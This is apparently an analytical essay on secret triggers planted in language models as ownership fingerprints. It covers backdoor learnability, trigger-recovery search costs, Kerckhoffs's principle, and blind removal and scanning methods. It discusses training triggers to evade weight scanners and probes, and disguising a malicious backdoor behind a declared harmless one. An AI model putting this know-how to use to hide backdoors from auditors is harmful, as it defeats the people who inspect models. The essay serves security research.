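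Let V(x) be 1 if x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. During fine-tuning, the model learns about V only from seeing which inputs come with the payload. Fine-tuning is therefore a method of learning V from labelled examples. If S is the set of examples, the method produces the rule

h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the payload for x; h(x) = 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor misses at most 5% of triggered inputs and misfires on at most 5% of others, h agrees with V at least 95% of the time. An auditor with a similar set of examples could run the same training and obtain an equally good rule. The auditor can therefore reconstruct any learnable V with no more examples than the poisoner used. If no efficient method can learn V, fine-tuning cannot install it. Basing V on a secret key does not change this, because the key affects the weights only through the labels.

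Kaneko tested both cases on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy case, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard case, the poisoner multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512.

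With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy case, and the auditor's models with 85% to 93%. In the hard case, both stayed at about 50%, or chance level. The backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples without learning the rule.

The proof is sound, but it supports a weaker conclusion about attackers than Khilar's summary suggests. It assumes the auditor has labelled examples that include triggered inputs, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not by itself supply them. If the trigger is a fixed phrase such as "Quartz ledger:", a single triggered example already contains the whole phrase. The theorem therefore does not show that an attacker can reconstruct the phrase from the weights. Khilar's scan needs no triggered examples, so its success is separate evidence.

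Reconstructing V also lets an attacker recognise a trigger, but not necessarily make one. An attacker who holds the model and knows the payload can already recognise a trigger by trying it. With a digital signature, anyone may know the check, but only the owner of the signing key can produce an input that passes. Kaneko's proof does not rule out installing such a check by fine-tuning, but this seems unlikely in practice because the models in the hard case failed to learn a rule much simpler than signature verification.

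Another of Kaneko's experiments put the auditor closer to an attacker's position. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The auditor had the backdoored model and knew the payload, but had no triggered examples. Kaneko used a trigger inversion method called PICCOLO to propose likely triggers, labelled them by whether the model produced the payload, and trained the auditor's model on the results. For one or two strings, training needed no more examples than it did with correct labels. For three to eight strings it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. A trigger with many required parts may be harder to reconstruct in practice, although this is not a cryptographic guarantee.

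A company that only fine-tunes on examples therefore has no proof that its trigger is hard to find. But the company controls the whole training process, unlike a poisoner who can only slip examples into someone else's training data, so it could write a signature check directly into the weights.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A proof that a trigger is undetectable doesn't guarantee that it will keep working, because someone may be able to remove it without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them.

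Their method grew out of an older technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user can pick a random number, such as 57, and have the program compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The user then has the program add 77 and 73, which gives 50. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result therefore almost always gives the correct sum, even if the user doesn't know which inputs cause errors.

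The same approach can bypass a backdoor, because the model never receives the input that would activate it. If the correct answers are close to a linear function, the auditor picks two random points on a line through the input of interest, queries the model at both, and extrapolates. Each point on its own looks like an ordinary random input, so a model that is accurate on most inputs will probably be correct on both. The auditor repeats this and takes the median. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables.

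But extrapolation magnifies errors. With 1,000 input variables, guaranteeing an answer within 1 unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on almost all inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues have similar results for polynomials and for functions built from a limited number of strong patterns. They also show that no such method can work for every task. If the correct answers have no structure, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting new labelled examples, so the auditor might as well train a new model.

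Answers to open-ended questions are not close to a linear function or a low-degree polynomial, so these theorems do not cover a chat model. A rival could still use the idea by having another model reword each question before the copied model sees it. Rewording would break an ordinary signature, and probably a message hidden in the wording too, but it would make responses somewhat slower and worse. The company might respond with error-correcting codes, which let a message survive limited damage, though heavy rewording could destroy too much of it. The 2022 paper suggests these codes against a related defence that adds random noise to inputs.

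### How close this is to a deployed language model

None of these proofs covers a trigger planted in a chat model by ordinary training. Kalavasis and colleagues describe their constructions, including the one for language models, as purely theoretical. The random Fourier features backdoor needs only one hidden layer, but how to implement it was still the subject of a paper four years later, *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* reports a backdoor that resisted a wide range of removal methods in modern image classifiers, but its undetectability rests on a conjecture.

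The closest work on language models compiles cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most of them. Kaneko credits this work to Draguns and colleagues in 2024 and lists its claimed property as "unelicitability", meaning an auditor cannot make the model produce the payload. But according to the summary published by MATS, a research and education programme, the backdoors are "not completely undetectable in white-box settings".

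That might be enough for an ownership mark, since the company wants to stop a rival from producing the trigger and may not mind if the rival knows it exists. But the rival can still look for the check and remove it. If that fails, the rival can withhold any answer that names the company when the company sends its signed question, because even a perfectly hidden trigger has to produce a readable disclosure.

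## What Kerckhoffs's principle implies for a secret trigger

A company that installs its trigger phrase by fine-tuning has no proof that the phrase is hard to find. It is relying on a secret, and Kerckhoffs's principle is an old rule in cryptography for judging whether a system relies on the right secret.

### The principle

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), listed six requirements for a cipher that an army's commanders could use among themselves for years. One is that the system must not require secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "secrecy" he meant hiding the tables, codebooks and devices that make the cipher work, not the key. Too many people would have to carry these things, and any battle might expose them. He recalls that a Spaniard stole the cipher of Suchet, one of Napoleon's generals, and used it to help his countrymen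 retake two towns. Another requirement is that users can remember the key without written notes and change it at will.

*Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives a modern version of the principle, in which security must depend only on the choice of key and designers should consider everything else public. It also draws a more general lesson, that a security system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. Designers should assume that the enemy already has the design, though they don't have to publish it.

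In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, because an enemy will probably work out any system eventually. He added that an enemy who is unsure of the method can treat it as part of the key. Suppose a rival thinks a company used one of eight published fingerprint designs, all equally likely. The rival's search becomes eight times longer, which is equivalent to adding only three bits to the key, since each bit doubles the number of possibilities.

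NIST, the US standards agency, applies the idea to computer systems in general. Its *Guide to General Server Security* (2008) advises that security should not depend on keeping the implementation or its components secret.

### What is left to keep secret

For a disclosure trigger, the principle means assuming that the rival knows the copied model has a trigger, how the company trained the trigger into it, and that the trigger makes the model print the company's name. The rival lacks only the trigger phrase, "Quartz ledger:".

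Some designs fail if the attacker knows how they work. The phishing tag designed by Pang and colleagues has a trigger that anyone can guess, so its security depends entirely on hiding the tag. Shannon put such methods in a separate class, concealment systems, which hide the existence of a message, as invisible ink does. He also pointed out that a cipher with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse it. The simplest version of the phishing tag has the same weakness, since an attacker who knows the design can delete the invisible character from every email.

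The identity trigger in *Backdoor4Good* would also fail if a company used it as published. Li and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent and meaningful, and their marker consists of the benchmark's initials and the words "identity mode". That suits a switch an operator uses openly, but they also describe the identity trigger as secret. A company that wanted secrecy would have to replace the published marker with a random one.

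A secret phrase works like a key if there are too many possible phrases to try, nothing the attacker holds reveals it, and the owner can use it without exposing it and replace it after a leak.

### How many phrases the attacker has to try

Shannon measured the size of a key by the logarithm of the number of possible keys, provided they are all equally likely. For four tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, this gives

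log₂(50,000⁴) = 4 × 15.6 ≈ 62 bits.

The table compares this with weaker cases. The last column gives the time to try every possibility at a million tries a second, a rate that would need far more hardware than most rivals have.

| What the attacker has to find | Possibilities | Bits | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random tokens | 6.3 × 10¹⁸ | 62 | 198,000 years |
| Three random tokens, with the fourth token and its position known | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 47 | 4 years |
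| Two words from a list of 50,000, then a colon | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 31 | 42 minutes |
| Two words from a list of 2,000 | 4 × 10⁶ | 22 | 4 seconds |
| One word from a list of 50,000, with the rest known | 50,000 | 16 | Less than a second |

The trigger "Quartz ledger:" has four tokens, but it consists of two English words and a colon. An attacker who guesses that form faces at most 31 bits of uncertainty, and about 16 once Khilar's weight scan has returned "ledger".

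A company can easily make the phrase longer. Nine random tokens give about 140 bits, more than the 128 bits of a common modern encryption key, and the random strings in SudoLM and BackdoorAlign are longer still. *Backdoor4Good* found that longer triggers were about as easy to train as short ones.

However, these counts assume that only the exact phrase works. A cipher usually produces nonsense if even one bit of the key is wrong, whereas a model may react to a phrase that is only partly right. If M of the N possible strings set off the payload, the attacker needs about N/M tries, so the phrase is worth only

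log₂(N / M) bits.

If any one of the four tokens is enough to activate the trigger, the attacker only has to try single tokens. Four of the 50,000 work, so the phrase provides about 14 bits of security instead of 62. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw something similar in their smallest model, where a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Having to allow for the failures adds only about one bit.

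The fingerprint that Li and Kim rebuilt did even worse. Random text in the trigger's template produced the payload about half the time. An attacker who knew the template would need about two tries to set off the payload, so the long random string provided only roughly one bit of protection.

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, found further evidence that a trigger is seldom unique. They planted three kinds of backdoor that made a model answer harmful questions, and tested them in two 7-billion-parameter models. They then made ten variants of each trigger by splitting words into syllables or groups of letters, and these could also produce harmful answers. The trigger's position usually made little difference. The activation rate was 38% to 70% at the start of the prompt and 34% to 68% in the middle. These backdoors were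 fairly unreliable, and each was trained on only 50 triggered examples, so a more carefully trained trigger might be more exact.

Khilar also thinks it plausible that close variants of a trigger will work, and so describes the scan as recovering a "trigger-equivalent token" rather than the trigger.

A defender can train the model to ignore near misses. *CTCC* uses a relation between different turns of a conversation as the trigger, and its training data includes examples meant to suppress the payload. The fingerprinted Llama 2 model produced the payload on 100% of triggers and on none of the suppression examples or ordinary inputs. Such training restores some of the lost bits, but only for the kinds of near miss the defender thought to test.

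If part of the phrase has some effect, the attacker can also find the tokens one at a time. In the simplest case this takes 4 × 50,000 = 200,000 tries, or about 18 bits. The Penn State searches work this way but take more tries.

Finally, the attacker has to know when a guess is right. Shannon explained that codebreakers can recognise a correct solution because most strings of letters aren't meaningful English. He estimated that about 30 letters are enough to solve a simple substitution cipher, in which each letter stands for another. The company's name makes a guess just as easy to check, because it would hardly ever appear in an answer about the capital of Peru unless the trigger had worked. Nobody can limit how many guesses a rival makes if they run the model on their own computers.

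### What the weights and the owner's queries give away

A well-designed login system runs each password through a function that nobody can feasibly reverse and stores only the output, so someone who steals the file still has to guess the passwords. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't protect a trigger this way. Microsoft's scanner recovered the exact phrase from most of the backdoored models it detected, and a longer phrase is no safer if the model outputs it.

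However, tests by Sun and colleagues and by Haselhorst and colleagues showed that leakage depends heavily on the trigger and the training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that Microsoft's scanner may miss triggers that vary or depend on context if the model is trained not to respond to near matches.

Kaneko applies Kerckhoffs's principle to malicious backdoors by assuming that the whole training procedure is public except the rule for recognising a trigger. A poisoner who plants a backdoor through labelled examples could try to put a secret key in the system prompt, but anyone who holds the complete system can read it. Kaneko excludes models that consult an outside service, for example to check a signature. Such a service would keep the key from a rival who copied the model, but the rival could disconnect the copy from the service.

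Even if no one can recover the phrase from the weights, the company exposes it by using it. The company has to send the phrase to the rival's service, where the rival can find it by searching the logs for answers that contain the company's name. This differs from a cipher key, which the two people who share it never show to the enemy.

The rival may be able to detect a disclosure before the model answers, as with the monitor by Zhong and Raghunathan. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. In models with planted backdoors, the probes predicted that the model was about to misbehave with a reported ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when the examples used to build them had nothing to do with the trigger. A company could try to train its trigger to evade a known probe, and it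 isn't clear that probes would work as well on a harmless disclosure.

One use can therefore end the phrase's secrecy. Kerckhoffs noted the same problem with ciphers, where an enemy who has deciphered one message can immediately read any later message in the same key. Li and Kim conclude that the fingerprint they tested can be used for only one verification, after which the owner has to plant a new fingerprint.

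### Replacing a phrase after a leak

The owner can plant a new phrase in the next version of its model, but not in copies that other people already have. Kerckhoffs considered the freedom to change keys essential, but also called it a deceptive advantage that an army should not count on during a long campaign. With those copies, the owner is worse off than Kerckhoffs's commanders, who could at least agree on a new key by messenger.

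Replacing the trigger is much easier if the provider runs the model. With BackdoorAlign, for example, the provider can choose a new secret string each time it fine-tunes a model, without telling the customer. Li and Kim see this repeated insertion as one reason the protection can last through later updates. A phrase in a hosted model can therefore meet the conditions for a key fairly well. In a released model, the same phrase meets only the length condition, and only if the model ignores phrases that nearly match.

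### Erasing the behaviour without the phrase

Even a perfect key would not protect an ownership mark from removal, just as encrypting a letter does not stop a courier from burning it. The mark has to survive while a rival has complete control of the model, so it must be hard to destroy as well as hard to read. Kaneko draws a similar distinction, saying that the results on reconstructing a trigger's rule do not cover removing the behaviour without identifying it.

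A secret trigger is more like a watermark in a chip design than like a cipher. *Kerckhoffs-Compliant Watermarking for Physical Design IP Protection* (2026) describes a watermarking method whose procedures are all public, with a secret key that selects which parts of a circuit layout carry the mark. An attacker without the key can look for physical features that reveal the marked parts, or disturb many parts in the hope of hitting the right ones. Disturbing many parts also changes unmarked ones, which may make the chip worse. The secret key therefore helps prevent removal if these blind changes do enough damage.

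In language models, an attacker can sometimes remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger and with little loss of normal performance. Li, Han and colleagues used their finding about trigger variants to build a removal method, DeCNIP. It searches for tokens that make the model process harmful requests as it processes ordinary ones. It then uses these stand-ins for the trigger to identify the neurons the backdoor depends on most, and disables those neurons. Across six open models, DeCNIP reduced the activation rate by more than 95% in relative terms, so a rate of 60% would fall below 3%. It changed 0.1% of the neurons and kept an average of 97% of the models' normal performance. The search requires knowing roughly what the payload does, but a defender who follows Kerckhoffs's principle already assumes the attacker knows this.

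*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) also aims to exploit the mechanisms that different backdoors share, and Bouger and colleagues cite a paper by Li and Kim on cleaning models without prior knowledge of the backdoor. None of this proves that blind removal will work on a given ownership mark, and Bouger and colleagues found that the fixed sentences they tested were hard to suppress.

Secrecy still helps the owner, because a rival who doesn't know the phrase can't test whether they have removed the trigger. The rival can reduce that uncertainty by planting similar triggers in a test copy and checking whether the same method removes them, but the real trigger may behave differently.

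### Secrecy as one layer of protection

Supporters of secret triggers can reply that few security measures are perfect and that a weak one may still be worth having. NIST's guide partly supports this. It recommends several layers of defence, so that an attacker who defeats one has not defeated the system, and advises that breaking a system should take more effort than the attacker's gain is worth.

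In the running example, the token-by-token search for a four-token phrase would take about two to three and a half days on one GPU, including tuning. At $3 an hour, that comes to roughly $200. A rival who plans to sell access to a stolen model would probably pay that without hesitation, though they would also need the skill to run the search. A phrase like this is more likely to catch people who copy a model carelessly than to stop anyone determined.

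Additional triggers add protection only if they fail independently. Suppose a removal method defeats any one trigger 90% of the time. With five independent triggers, the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

If all five have the same form and payload, whatever removes one may remove them all, and the chance stays close to 10%.

Li and Kim consider the objection that developers should rely on cryptography and system controls, such as encrypted access, platform monitoring, and attestation (in which a computer proves what software it is running), instead of triggers in the model. They accept that such controls can give stronger guarantees and do not want triggers to replace them. They explain that developers still use triggers because applying cryptography to large models is complicated and resource-intensive, whereas planting a fingerprint takes few resources. They allow that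 a trigger may serve as a "lightweight layer", but argue that everyone should presume it insecure until standard tests show otherwise.

Whether a trigger is worth using depends on its purpose. A company that wants to restrict access to medical answers on a hosted service can check a user's account before the question reaches the model, which is simpler and safer than putting a password inside the model. But access controls can't help show who owns a model once a thief has the unencrypted weights. Only something in the model itself is copied with it, so a trigger can still help show ownership, even if unreliably.

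*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) notes that early modern cryptographers defended their methods with informal arguments and considered them secure until someone broke them. Formal definitions and proofs came later. Most trigger designs are still at the informal stage. *MEraser* (2025), which presents a method for erasing fingerprints, concludes that all existing planted fingerprints must trade stealth against reliable verification.

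### Designs that need less secrecy

A defender can depend less on a secret phrase by keeping an essential part of the mechanism away from the attacker, as the designs with a private adapter do. These designs require the suspect model's weights, so they suit a court-ordered inspection or an internal audit better than a test of a rival's service.

A provider that runs its own model can also put the secret in the software that generates text. *Know the Design, Pick the Attack* (2026) describes a text watermark in which everything is public except a seed, a number the software uses to generate several lists of tokens. The grammar of each sentence determines which list applies to the next one, and the software adds a fixed amount to the score of every token on that list, so those tokens appear slightly more often. Anyone can work out when the list changes, but an attacker who wants to forge the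 watermark has to learn the lists from marked text. The seed isn't in the weights, so a provider could choose a new one for future text. But this watermark cannot protect a stolen model, because the thief can run the weights without the watermarking software.

A company that needs the trigger inside the weights can plant many triggers and use each one only once. HashChain, called Chain&Hash earlier, suits this approach. According to *EverTracer* (2025), HashChain's triggers are natural questions, and a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking number, gives each question a different answer word. A rival who sees one question and its answer learns little about the others.

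The answers don't name the company, which makes a rival's guesses harder to check. The evidence comes from several correct answers together. If the answers come from a list of 256 words, for example, and an unrelated model has a 1 in 256 chance of giving the right word each time, it would get three in a row right about once in 17 million attempts. But if the hash that selects each answer depends only on the question, a rival who knows the method can calculate the expected answer to any question and check whether the model gives it. To prevent this, the company would need to include a secret key in the calculation. Even then, the rival could look for questions that the model answers with unusual confidence, as in the attacks by Nasery and colleagues, or use a removal method that works on many triggers at once.

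A company could also publish its trigger. Anyone could then send the phrase to a service that claims to run the company's model, and a reply without the expected line would suggest that someone had altered or replaced the model. This might catch a host that has quietly switched to a cheaper model or fine-tuned away part of the original. However, a dishonest host could easily defeat the check by recognising the public phrase and returning the expected line itself. A missing line can also have an innocent explanation, such as a customer's own fine-tuning, and it cannot prove theft, because every unrelated model would fail to return the line too.

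Signed weights are a better way to detect changes to a model file. The developer signs the whole file, so changing even one weight makes the signature invalid. This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle completely, since the method is public and the signing key never leaves the developer. But the person checking needs the file. A customer who can only send questions to a service can't tell which file it runs, and a thief has no reason to share the file. With attestation, the host's hardware could report which file it has loaded, but the host would have to cooperate.

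### The conflict with honest scanning

A disclosure trigger can also cause trouble for people who aren't trying to steal anything. Companies that download models may scan them for malicious backdoors, and a scan doesn't show why a trigger was planted. Khilar also tested the weight scan as a simple detector, which flags a model if its highest standardised token score exceeds the highest found in clean models. The detector requires no knowledge of the payload, so in principle a phrase that reveals the model's maker would set it off just like one that disables safeguards. After a correction for differences in training, it flagged every backdoored model in a test of 50 suspects and none of six clean ones.

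A cautious customer might reject the flagged model or run a removal method on it, erasing the company's mark in good faith. The company could train the trigger to evade scanners, for example with the penalty that defeated Khilar's test. But customers would then have reason to wonder what else the company had hidden, and the published technique would work equally well for hiding a malicious backdoor.

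The company could instead declare that the model contains an ownership trigger. This would give up no secrecy, because under Kerckhoffs's principle the company should assume that the attacker already knows this. To let customers identify the trigger, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the phrase. A customer whose scanner recovered the phrase could hash it and check for a match. A rival could also use the published hash to check guesses without running the model. If the phrase were two words from a list of 2,000, the rival could hash all four million candidates in a few seconds, so publishing the hash would be safe only with a long random phrase. The check would also fail if a scanner returned just one word of the phrase or a substitute, because any change to the phrase produces a completely different hash.

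The company could give the phrase to a trusted auditor instead. But the auditor could leak it, just as Li and Kim warn that central registries of fingerprints could leak the secrets they hold. The auditor would also have to test what the declared phrase does and keep looking for other triggers, because a poisoner could declare one harmless trigger to explain away a scanner's warning about another.
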